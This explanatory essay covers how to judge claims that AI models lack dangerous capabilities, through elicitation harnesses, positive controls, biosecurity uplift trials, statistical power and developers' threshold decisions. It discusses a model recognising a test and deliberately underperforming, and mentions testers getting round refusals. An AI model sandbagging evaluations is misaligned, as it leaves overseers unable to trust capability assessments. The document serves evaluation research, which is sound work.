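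The Standard scores could easily have misled a tester into concluding that Astra was near the limit of its ability. Raising effort from medium to high added 16 points, but the next step added only four or five, and the one after that three. Extra effort could achieve little more in that harness, but a different harness produced a far higher score.

More effort didn't always help, since Astra did worse at low effort than at none in the Standard harness. It didn't always cost more either. The Standard run at maximum effort cost about $26,000, while the one with no effort cost nearly $50,000. Testers who report only their spending therefore leave out much of what readers need to know.

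According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter harness shows how well a model works with the memory features its developer designed for it. Someone claiming that a model lacks an ability should test it with those features if real users will have them. Harding and Sharadin recommend giving each model its best conditions even when comparing models, because identical conditions can lower one model's performance more than another's.

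Comparing models using scores from different harnesses is a mistake. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many articles, including one of TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

### Positive controls

Testers can find out how reliably their set-up detects a capability by trying it on a positive control, a model already known to have that capability. If the test often misses the capability in that model, a failure on another model isn't strong evidence that the other model lacks it.

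Kaur uses two rates to calculate how strong that evidence is. The first, q₁, is the chance that a procedure succeeds if the capability is present. The second, q₀, is the chance that it appears to succeed if the capability is absent, perhaps because the model guesses well or the scorer makes a mistake. The likelihood ratio for one failure is (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀), and the amount of evidence in bits is

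|log₂[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]|

One bit of evidence for absence halves the odds that the capability is present. The table shows the effect of one failed campaign (a team's complete attempt to bring out the capability) when presence and absence start out equally likely.

| q₁ | q₀ | Evidence from one failure | Probability of presence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 3.17 bits | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.85 bits | 36% |
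| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.58 bits | 40% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 bits | 50% |

In the first row, a failure is nine times as likely if the capability is absent as if it is present. Kaur calculates that testers would need about 4,400 ordinary benchmark prompts, all without a harmful response, to get equally strong evidence that a harm rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. A good procedure can therefore save a great deal of testing.

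In the last row, failure is equally likely whether the capability is present or absent, so it provides no evidence. This is why Kaur objects to reporting only the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which testers get harmful output. A procedure that succeeds against nearly every model doesn't distinguish dangerous models from safe ones.

According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build models that could serve as positive controls but almost never report how often their procedures succeed on them. Even a reported rate may be imprecise. If a procedure succeeds in nine of ten independent campaigns on a control, q₁ is probably between 56% and nearly 100%. If q₁ is 56% and q₀ is still 0.1, a failure provides only about one bit of evidence instead of 3.17.

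The control should also be about as hard to detect as the weakest capability that testers care about. If that capability is a 10% success rate, five attempts have only a 41% chance of detecting it, but they will almost certainly detect a control that succeeds 80% of the time. An easily detected control can therefore make a weak test look excellent, just as testing a search method where snakes are common can make it look better than it will be where they are rare.

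A model may also recognise a test and deliberately underperform. Kaur points out that q₁ measured on a cooperative control is then too high for the target model. If q₁ is 0.9 on the control, but a capable target would underperform in half of all campaigns, the target's true q₁ is 0.45. With q₀ at 0.1, one failure then provides 0.71 bits of evidence instead of 3.17. Testers don't know how often the target would underperform, so they can't make this correction reliably.

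Repeating the test may not help, because campaigns can all fail for the same reason, like pond visits in one cold spring. If there is a 20% chance that a capable model would underperform in every campaign, no number of failures can provide more than 2.3 bits of evidence that the ability is absent. Kaur argues more generally that if one strategy governs everything a model does under test, combining tests can't provide more information than that strategy lets through.

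### What would count against a claim of absence

One objection is that anyone who wants to believe in an ability can blame the test for a failure, by saying that the mirror was too small, the prompt was poor or the model was holding back. If every failure can be excused this way, no evidence can count against the ability.

Plotnik and colleagues treat Happy's one pass on the mark test as compelling evidence that elephants can recognise themselves. They explain the later failures by saying that elephants may lose interest in a mark, and that animals that cover themselves in mud may not care about a spot of paint. These explanations are plausible, but if we accept them, no further failure by the same three elephants could count against the claim.

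They did, however, encourage tests of other elephants, which could count against it. If a third of elephants pass their first mark test, as happened at the Bronx Zoo, the chance that eight new elephants would all fail is only about 4% (0.67⁸). Eight failures would be reasonable grounds for rejecting a pass rate that high, if researchers had agreed on the mirror and procedure beforehand.

A good complaint about a test should therefore identify a change and predict its effect. OpenAI met this standard in its complaint about ARC-AGI-3. It named two settings, changed them and reported the new score. If the score had stayed at 13.3%, the complaint would have been much weaker. The objection that somebody might find a better prompt is always true, so it is no stronger against one claim of absence than against any other.

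People who claim absence can make the same mistake in the other direction. No test can establish that a model would fail under every method of bringing out a capability, but a single reproduced success can refute that claim. Kaur calculates that if the procedure has a 1% false-positive rate, such a success has a likelihood ratio of about 100 in favour of the capability.

A narrower claim is easier to test. For example, a developer could claim that a skilled programmer with a month to work and $10,000 of computing will succeed on fewer than 10% of attempts at a stated set of tasks, using any tools released before 1 January 2027. Another team could refute this by showing a success rate above 10% within those limits. A team that spent $1 million wouldn't refute it, but might show that the developer had chosen the wrong limit.

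A developer claiming that a model lacks an ability should state how much elicitation it tried, including the prompts, tools, further training and compute. Otherwise an outsider can't tell whether a later success contradicts the original result or came from elicitation that the original test didn't include. The developer should also report whether the testers tried several kinds of help or only more of one kind. In the Standard harness, Astra's scores seemed to level off as its reasoning effort rose, but changing what it could remember made a large difference.

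Naming a user makes it harder to choose limits that make a test too easy to pass. A developer who allowed testers only one prompt and five minutes could make a claim that was refutable but useless. If the user reaches the model through a website, testers can keep the website's filters in place and vary the prompts. If the user can download and retrain the model, testers must allow for retraining too. Harding and Sharadin make a related distinction between what a model can do in general and what it can do where a developer deploys it. A model behind a perfect filter could still produce harmful output, even though users would never receive it.

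The claim needs an expiry date because tools and methods improve even if the model doesn't change. OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score without retraining it. When the date passes, the developer should repeat the test with current methods or stop making the claim. Important new tools may justify retesting sooner, so the developer should say in advance which kinds of change would end the claim early.

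Kaur's template for reporting failed searches already has fields for the elicitation procedure, the threat model, and q₁ with the positive control used to measure it, but not for an expiry date. Adding one would take almost no effort. Testing whether the claim still holds would take more, particularly if outsiders don't have enough access to the model to do it themselves.

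## Trials in which AI help made no significant difference

Researchers can test a claim about a particular kind of user with an uplift trial. They recruit people like that user, randomly assign them to use either the internet alone or the internet and an AI model, and compare how well the two groups do the same tasks. They need the internet-only group because a model that only repeats what a search engine would find adds little danger.

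These trials tend to have low power. Participants are expensive, and OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) gives another reason to recruit few of them: every trial exposes a new group of people to information about biological threats. Success is also often rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate, a trial needs about 40 people per group if 30% succeed without AI, about 320 if 6.6% do, and about 2,300 if 1% do. People also differ widely in skill, and if the spread of their scores doubles, the trial needs four times as many participants. Finally, researchers often measure many outcomes, so they must either accept more false alarms or use a stricter test for each outcome.

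### Two trials from January 2024

In a study by the American research institute RAND, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), 12 teams of three researchers played attackers planning a biological attack. Three teams worked on each of four scenarios, one with only the internet and two with an AI model from summer 2023 as well. The teams had seven weeks, and experts then scored their plans for viability from 1 to 9.

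Teams with AI scored on average 0.22 points lower than teams without it (p = 0.64). Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models could not help with planning a biological attack. Their figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better, and the trial had only about an even chance of detecting a true gain of one point.

The low scores are more reassuring than the lack of a significant difference. The internet-only teams averaged 3.5, so even a one-point gain would have left the typical plan far below 7, the lowest score for a satisfactory plan. But Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that the teams may have lacked the expertise to imitate real attackers, which would lower the scores regardless of the models' abilities. One of the two models also refused to answer many detailed questions, and its users went back to searching the internet.

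Three extra teams, all with AI, showed how much the choice of people matters. Two had little experience of biology or AI, and their plans scored lowest and third lowest of the 15. The third team, skilled at getting round a model's refusals, scored highest, although its plan skipped a review that had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. Its members got their biology mainly from published papers. The three teams' scores differed by up to four points, so an average difference of 0.22 between groups of four and eight teams is very hard to interpret.

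OpenAI's trial of GPT-4 had 100 participants: 50 biology experts with PhDs and 50 students. Half of each group had GPT-4 as well as the internet. All answered questions about five stages of creating a biological threat, and graders who didn't know who had used GPT-4 marked the answers for accuracy on a ten-point scale. The average score was higher with GPT-4 by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. Neither difference was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift".

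The trial can't show whether AI helps experts more than students, because the two groups used different versions of GPT-4. The experts had a research version that didn't refuse dangerous questions, while the students spent some of their time trying to get round refusals.

Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that both teams may have overstated their conclusions. RAND, for example, had studied only the ability to write a plan.

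### The dispute over OpenAI's correction

OpenAI compared the groups on five measures and five tasks, separately for experts and students, and applied a Bonferroni correction. It acknowledged in a footnote that if it had tested only total accuracy, with no correction, the difference would have been significant.

If OpenAI counted every combination, it ran 50 tests, and each needed a p-value below 0.001. Suppose GPT-4 raised scores by half a standard deviation. With 25 people per group, a single one-sided test at the 5% level would miss this gain about 45% of the time. At the 0.1% level, it would miss it about 91% of the time. The correction kept the risk of any false alarm across the 50 tests to 5%, but it made misses much more likely.

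The psychologist Gary Marcus objected that this correction is meant for researchers who try many comparisons with no clear hypothesis and report whichever one turns out significant. OpenAI had an obvious question from the start, whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate, and he thought the company should have answered it with one uncorrected test.

He is right if total accuracy was the main outcome all along. If OpenAI had chosen it only after seeing that it was significant, the test would have needed some correction. Researchers can avoid this argument by naming one main outcome in advance.

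Some of Marcus's other evidence is weaker. On each of the five tasks, experts with GPT-4 were more likely to score at least 8 out of 10, and he compares this to five coins all landing tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 experts did every task, so if the GPT-4 group happened to include more capable people, it would have tended to do better on all five. On one task he cites, four of 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8, compared with one of 25 without it. If five experts score that high, chance alone would put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time, and Marcus chose this task after seeing the results.

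OpenAI wrote that most statistical methods aim to limit false alarms, but that in tests of dangerous models a miss may do much more harm than a false alarm. That is a good argument against the correction OpenAI used.

### Novices in a laboratory

OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), which evaluates AI models. But answering questions is different from working in a laboratory, and earlier trials of hands-on work had ten participants or fewer, or covered only short tasks.

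In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use AI as well. The AI group could use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, though none involved a dangerous virus. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

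The main outcome, which Hong and colleagues named in advance, was completing all three tasks in the core of the sequence. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so (p = 0.759).

The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it (p = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. But Hong and colleagues tested four tasks as secondary outcomes and, unlike OpenAI, did not correct for multiple comparisons. If AI made no difference and the tests were independent, at least one of the four would reach significance up to 19% of the time. The cell culture result is therefore only moderate evidence that AI helped, though it is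 a good reason to run another trial.

Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and 21 of those steps were completed by a larger share of the AI group than of the other group. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because people who complete a late step have usually completed the earlier ones too, so a group that leads on the early steps tends to lead on the later ones.

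After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. Given the model and its priors, there is a 95% chance that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval) and an 85.5% chance that AI helps at all. Combining the tasks makes the estimate more precise but assumes that AI's effect on one task is informative about its effect on another.

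The 1.4 is also a per-task figure. If AI made success at each of three successive tasks 1.4 times as likely, completing all three would be about 2.7 times as likely. In this trial, however, the model's estimate for the core sequence was 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35, because AI seemed to help more with some tasks than others.

### What the trial rules out

By the logic of a non-inferiority test, the null hypothesis would be that AI raises the success rate by at least some margin. The same nine successes then lead to different conclusions depending on the margin:

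| Smallest effect of AI that would matter | One-sided p-value | Ruled out at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate doubles | 0.07 | No |
| Success rate triples | 0.01 | Yes |
| Success rate rises by 5 percentage points | 0.06 | No |
| Success rate rises by 10 percentage points | 0.006 | Yes |

The trial is therefore good evidence that these models did not triple novices' chances of completing the core sequence, but it does not rule out a doubling. Hong and colleagues write that AI "did not substantially increase" completion, which is justified only if a doubling isn't substantial. Active Site, the organisation that ran the trial, is more careful in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* It reports that AI gave no statistically significant advantage on the most demanding measure.

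Margins in ratios and in percentage points can lead to different conclusions. Doubling a 6.6% success rate means raising it by 6.6 points, and the data rule out a rise that large (p = 0.03). But they don't rule out a doubling, because the true rate without AI could be lower than 6.6%. If it were 3.9%, doubling it would give only 7.8%, and four successes among 77 people would be unsurprising.

A margin should reflect how much harm the extra successes could do, but little is known about that. OpenAI wrote that nobody yet knew how much additional access to information would be dangerous. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. The trial rules out a fivefold uplift for the models of mid-2025.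 But someone who wants to prevent a much smaller increase in the risk of an outbreak needs a stricter margin, and this trial may be too small to test it.

### Power for an effect chosen in advance

Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power, expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core sequence. Experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) expected 12% and 27%, which would have given the trial about 77% power. Both sets of predictions were much too high.

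At the actual rate of 6.6%, a doubling would mean a difference of 6.6 percentage points. With 76 and 77 people in the groups, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.066 × 0.934/76 + 0.132 × 0.868/77) ≈ 0.048

The expected difference is therefore about 1.37 standard errors. A two-sided test at the 5% level requires 1.96, and the normal approximation gives about a 28% chance of reaching that. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which would have 39% power by the same approximation. But their test was also exact, which makes it stricter when successes are few, and its power is about 29%. If AI had doubled the success rate, a trial of this size would have found no significant difference about seven times in ten.

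Hong and colleagues calculated 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% to detect a tripling. They took the success rate without AI from the data, but not the effect of AI. This matters because "observed power", which researchers sometimes calculate as the power to detect exactly the effect they saw, adds nothing to the p-value. A result at the threshold of significance has an observed power of about 50%, and a less significant result always has less.

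The AI group did slightly worse in this trial, so the observed power to detect a benefit is about 2%. A trial with a million people and identical success rates in both groups would have an observed power of only 5%, although it would be excellent evidence that AI made almost no difference. Low observed power therefore can't distinguish a weak trial from a strong one. The power to detect a doubling can, because the effect size used to calculate it doesn't depend on the trial's results.

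This kind of power calculation is still rough if the success rate without AI is uncertain. Five successes among 76 people are consistent with a true rate from about 3% to 14%. Over that range, the power of a two-sided test to detect a doubling rises from about 14% to 60%. After the trial, a confidence interval is usually more useful than a power calculation because it takes the results into account. Power matters most before the trial, when researchers can still recruit more people or choose tasks that more of them will finish.

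### Large gains on computer-based tasks

Other researchers have found large gains with some of the same models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also outperformed experts without AI on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

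Only 57 people took part. Ten of them, with no science background, answered many questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. Comparing each person's answers under the two conditions increases power because differences in skill largely cancel out. The other 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long task each. Many answers from a small group can show fairly precisely how much AI helped that group, but they are weaker evidence of how much it would help other people. Participants also knew when they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried.

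These results don't contradict the laboratory trial. Laboratory work takes practical skill as well as knowledge, and participants in both groups of that trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Novices may also have got less from the models than a skilled user would. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. But participants who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, so more use alone might not have helped.

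Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus if they had AI. The institute also said that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. To know how much of that success is due to AI, one would also need the success rate of similar novices without it.

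### How quickly a null result goes out of date

Marcus warned in his criticism of OpenAI that a null result for GPT-4 would not show that GPT-5 was safe. RAND's result went out of date quickly. TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* describes a test of practical virology on which o3 scored 43.8% and experts averaged 22.1% in their own specialties. Brent and McKelvey concluded in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025) that models could already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. Zhang and colleagues add that Anthropic's internal trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 found notable uplift for novices planning to acquire such weapons.

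Mouton and colleagues may have been right about the models of 2023, but they said they hadn't measured how far those models fell short. Without that measurement, readers couldn't judge whether the result would hold for the next generation of models or for several.

OpenAI released GPT-5 six weeks into Hong and colleagues' eight-week trial, and the AI group could use it from then on. The last session was in August 2025, and the paper appeared in February 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do, because both the models and novices' skill at using them are likely to improve.

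Large trials are too slow to repeat for every release. A faster approach is to give each new model the computer-based tests that the models in the last trial took. If the new model does much better, developers should stop relying on the old null result until someone runs another trial, because the last one tested a weaker model than people can now use. A higher score wouldn't prove that the new model helps novices in a laboratory, since o3 scored well and the trial that included it found no significant benefit.

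## How AI developers decide that a capability is ruled out

Developers release new models faster than anyone can run laboratory trials, and quicker tests often fail to establish whether a model has a dangerous capability. The leading companies' policies, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, list capability thresholds, such as being able to help an amateur make a known biological weapon, and the safeguards a company must have once a model reaches each one. When testers can't tell whether a model has reached a threshold, the company's decision rule determines what happens next.

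### Three decision rules

A company may wait to strengthen its safeguards until someone has shown that a model has the capability. Absence is then the null hypothesis, and a test too weak to detect the capability leaves the safeguards unchanged. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently minimise the risks of a model that reaches a "High" threshold before deploying it. If a model reaches the more serious "Critical" threshold, the framework also requires safeguards during development.

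A company may strengthen its safeguards unless testers have ruled out a dangerous capability, which makes the null hypothesis that the model has the capability. In 2025, Anthropic's policy required stronger protections for any model that had reached a capability threshold or that the company had not yet found to be "sufficiently far below" it.

Or a company may add safeguards as a precaution before it has determined whether the model has the capability. This resembles classifying a species as "possibly extinct".

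| Rule | Null hypothesis | After a weak test | Likelier error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act once shown | Capability is absent | No new safeguards | False absence |
| Act unless ruled out | Capability is present | New safeguards | Missed absence |
| Act while undecided | Neither | New safeguards for now | Missed absence, until somebody decides |

Suppose the threshold is a 10% success rate and testers make 20 attempts. A company that adds safeguards only after proof that a model exceeds the threshold needs at least five successes, and a model with a true rate of 20% will produce fewer than that 63% of the time. A company that adds safeguards unless it can rule the capability out will add them even for a model that fails every time, because 20 failures aren't enough to rule out a 10% rate. With 100 attempts, the first company would detect the 20% model 87% of the time, and the second would rule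 out the capability in a model with a 2% rate 95% of the time.

### From Claude Opus 4 to GPT-6 Astra

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These include stronger security against model theft, and programs called classifiers that screen conversations and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not needed these protections.

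Anthropic had tested Opus 4 with uplift trials, expert red-teaming and several sets of virology tasks. *System card* (2025) reports that the company could not rule out that the model gave the kind of help ASL-3 is meant to guard against. But in *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company wrote that it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections, that its policy allowed a higher standard than it was sure it needed, and that it might remove the protections after more tests. The decision therefore combined two rules. Anthropic would have had to act if it could not rule the capability out, but its precautionary language made the step look voluntary and temporary.

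OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks for users. It treated the system as High capability in biology without definitive evidence that the system had reached that threshold. So OpenAI doesn't always wait for proof, even though its framework refers to models that "reach" a threshold.

A year later OpenAI faced the same choice over GPT-6 Astra and cyber attacks. A model is Critical in this area if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target from only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Astra being Critical. It cited internal evaluations and expert assessments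 but gave no scores, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it still called the evidence preliminary.

*Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI assigned Astra the Critical level on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on a public benchmark of known flaws, but those flaws might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did far better on this test than the previous model and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

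Successes like these prove that a model can do at least that much. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that it may still be unclear how far the ability carries over to other tasks. OpenAI had to generalise from examples that came mainly from one browser and one operating system, because its definition requires exploits in "many" systems. But the question stayed undecided for only 25 days.

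Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, assesses the model against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model with CB-1 capabilities can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons. A model with CB-2 capabilities can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2, because it differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1, released three weeks earlier, and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2.

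Anthropic had compared Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5 in much the same way. Such comparisons can miss a large change that happens in small steps, so the conclusion about Opus 5.5 depends on the earlier conclusions being right.

### One negative finding in detail

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes four main kinds of evidence on CB-2:

| Test | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Experts plan attacks with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4 | A panel of specialists | Median of 2 in biology; nobody gave a 4 |
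| Biologists design a defence against an engineered crop disease | Five teams, 16 hours | Graders could not reliably tell specialist teams from generalist ones |
| Model predicts and designs RNA sequences | Eight attempts, compared with 57 skilled people | Better than 75% of the people on both main scores |
| Model predicts which altered virus shells will assemble | Eight attempts in each of five set-ups | Beat a standard protein model using its own knowledge alone |

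In the last two tests, Mythos 5.1 passed benchmarks that Anthropic had set for "notable capability". Anthropic concluded that the model matched the top performers on the American labour market at the RNA task. It still judged that the model could not replace a world-leading specialist, mainly because of what people reported after working with it. They said it made over-optimistic plans, ignored constraints such as limited laboratory space, sometimes misrepresented published findings and rarely produced new ideas.

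Anthropic doesn't state what result would have changed its verdict. Passing the two benchmarks wasn't enough, because Anthropic regards those tests as "necessary but insufficient". This reasoning is sound, since designing a sequence is only one part of developing a weapon. But it means the tests could have supported a claim of absence only if the model had failed them. A score of 4 from an expert, which stands for insights comparable to those of a world-leading specialist, would presumably have counted against the verdict, but Anthropic doesn't say how many 4s would have changed it.

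It also gives no power calculation or upper bound for the verdict. If ten independent experts had all given scores below 4, the 95% upper bound on the share of such experts who would give a 4 would still be 26%. Scores also varied widely. Two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0, meaning it helped no more than a textbook or simple web search. A panel with this much variation could easily miss a capability that a more skilled user would bring out.

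The crop-disease exercise comes closest to the definition of CB-2, because it tested whether AI could make up for missing expertise. Frontier Design Group, which ran it with Anthropic, concluded that generalists had nearly matched specialists, and Anthropic agreed. But two specialist teams and three generalist teams are too few to show this. Even if both specialist teams had outscored all three generalist teams, a one-sided rank test would have given a p-value of 10%. The specialists were also not necessarily world-leading, so matching them would not establish CB-2.

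Another problem is that most participants used an earlier version of the model without the usual safety training, which Anthropic gave them to avoid refusals. Anthropic suspects that this version was somewhat worse in the respects that decided the verdict, and says this modestly reduces its confidence. It also saw similar weaknesses in the final model.

Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, supplied the two sequence tests and graded the RNA task, and independent experts graded the crop-disease plans. Anthropic weighed the results and drew the conclusion itself. It also cites METR's outside assessment of Mythos 5.1 as support, but that assessment covered AI research, not biology.

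The verdict may well be right, since the weaknesses are specific and both experts and generalists reported them. But an outsider can't work out the risk of a false absence. As a positive control, Anthropic could mix plans written by world-leading specialists with plans written using the model, and see how often reviewers give the specialists' plans a 4. If they seldom do, the lack of 4s for the model is only weak evidence that it lacks the capability.

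Anthropic also limited the damage a wrong conclusion would do. Although it had declared CB-2 absent, it gave Mythos 5.1 the same expanded biology safeguards as Mythos 5, which were stricter than those on weaker models.

### What an inability argument needs

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) describes inability arguments, which hold that a model couldn't cause the harm even if nobody tried to stop it, as "core to safety cases so far". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one that breaks the claim into several red lines, with evidence that the model has crossed none of them. *Safety Cases* (2024) sets out the premises such an argument needs:

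1. Testers have identified the strategies by which users or the model could cause unacceptable harm if nothing restricted the model.
2. They have designed proxy tasks, such that a model that can't do the tasks can't carry out the strategies.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks, even after further training on them.
4. This training reliably brings out what the model can do.
5. The model will remain unable to do the tasks while it is in use, even if it learns or someone modifies it.
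6. The testers are good enough, compared with users and the model, at thinking of harmful strategies.

Power and upper bounds apply only to the claim that the model fails the proxy tasks. A developer could establish that claim with thousands of attempts and still be wrong to rule out the capability, because the tasks were poorly chosen or someone later retrained the model. If the six premises were independent and each had a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be only 74%. If any premise were false, the capability could still be absent, but the argument wouldn't have shown it.

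The proxy tasks are often far removed from the harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives the example of an amateur building a biological weapon with AI. Nobody can test that directly, but testers can check whether a model helps someone pass a multiple-choice test on making a pathogen. Failing such an easy test would be good evidence that the model is of little use to the amateur, but passing it would be much weaker evidence that the model is useful, as the laboratory trial of novices showed.

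Failing a test is weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability when the pass mark is strict. In one of Anthropic's tests for CB-1, a model designs DNA fragments that could assemble into dangerous viruses while evading the checks run by companies that sell DNA. Even the "low concern" level requires the model to meet five criteria for all ten viruses with at least one method. A model with a 90% chance of meeting the criteria for each virus would succeed on all ten only 35% of the time. Mythos 5.1 succeeded on one of the ten. Anthropic plans to drop the test because its scoring may pass designs that wouldn't work and reject some that would.

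Inability arguments become harder to make as models improve, because models stop failing the proxy tasks. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, notes that in one experimental set-up the model made a task run 427 times faster, against a threshold of 100 times. Anthropic's verdict that the model fell short of the next autonomy threshold then rested mainly on impressions and a survey of 16 employees. If all 16 had judged the model to fall short, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar colleagues who disagreed would have been 17%. That bound assumes independent answers, which colleagues who talk to one another do not give. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought the release was correct but the process was "breaking down".

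Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026 to put less weight on ruling thresholds in or out and more on an overall judgment of risk, according to *Section 2*, a summary of its assessment of a later model. An overall judgment reflects the evidence better than a forced yes or no, but it makes it harder to tell which way the company will lean when the evidence is weak.

### Verdicts since October 2026

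Google released its Gemini 4 Argon model in the autumn. Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google could not rule out various thresholds in its safety summary.

In November Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and again concluded that the model fell short of the CB-2 threshold. In a new exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' plans without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agreed with the conclusion but asked what higher number would have reversed it.

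He disagreed with Anthropic about another threshold, for AI that doubles the pace of AI research. METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of 1.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.62 to 2.28. When it refitted its model 100 times, 32 of the estimates were 2 or more. The interval extends both below and above 2, so it neither shows a doubling nor rules one out. A company that acts only once a doubling is shown need not act on this evidence, but one that acts unless a doubling is ruled out must. If the 32% is treated as a rough probability that the threshold has been crossed, declaring it uncrossed is justified only if doing so wrongly would be at most about twice as bad as wrongly declaring it crossed.

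The estimate covered work with a stronger unreleased model, so it doesn't apply exactly to Mythos 5.2. Anthropic said that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. But in an investor filing the day after the release, the company said it had met the threshold because of the acceleration it expected from future models, since its policy covers both observed and expected acceleration. Anthropic also warned in the filing that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened, which would be a false absence.

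OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers separate sets of tests for the High and Critical levels in biology. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes one exploratory test, which asks the model to predict the results of unpublished experiments. OpenAI had only 21 results to use. A model that predicted 15 of them correctly could have a true accuracy anywhere from 48% to 89%, so a test this small can hardly distinguish good judgment from guessing.

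OpenAI also gave the model to an outside group before release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes in biological ability and no distinct step up. SecureBio could test a version without biological safeguards, which reduces the risk of mistaking refusal for inability. SecureBio had 18 days from first access to its final report. In that time, it found that an early version, with the outer layer of classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading DNA screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused them all.

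### Incentives to find nothing

A company that declares a capability absent can sell the model sooner and with fewer restrictions. It usually also chooses the tests, the number of attempts and the experts. If the company is required to rule the capability out, it no longer gains from weak tests, but it can still move the threshold.

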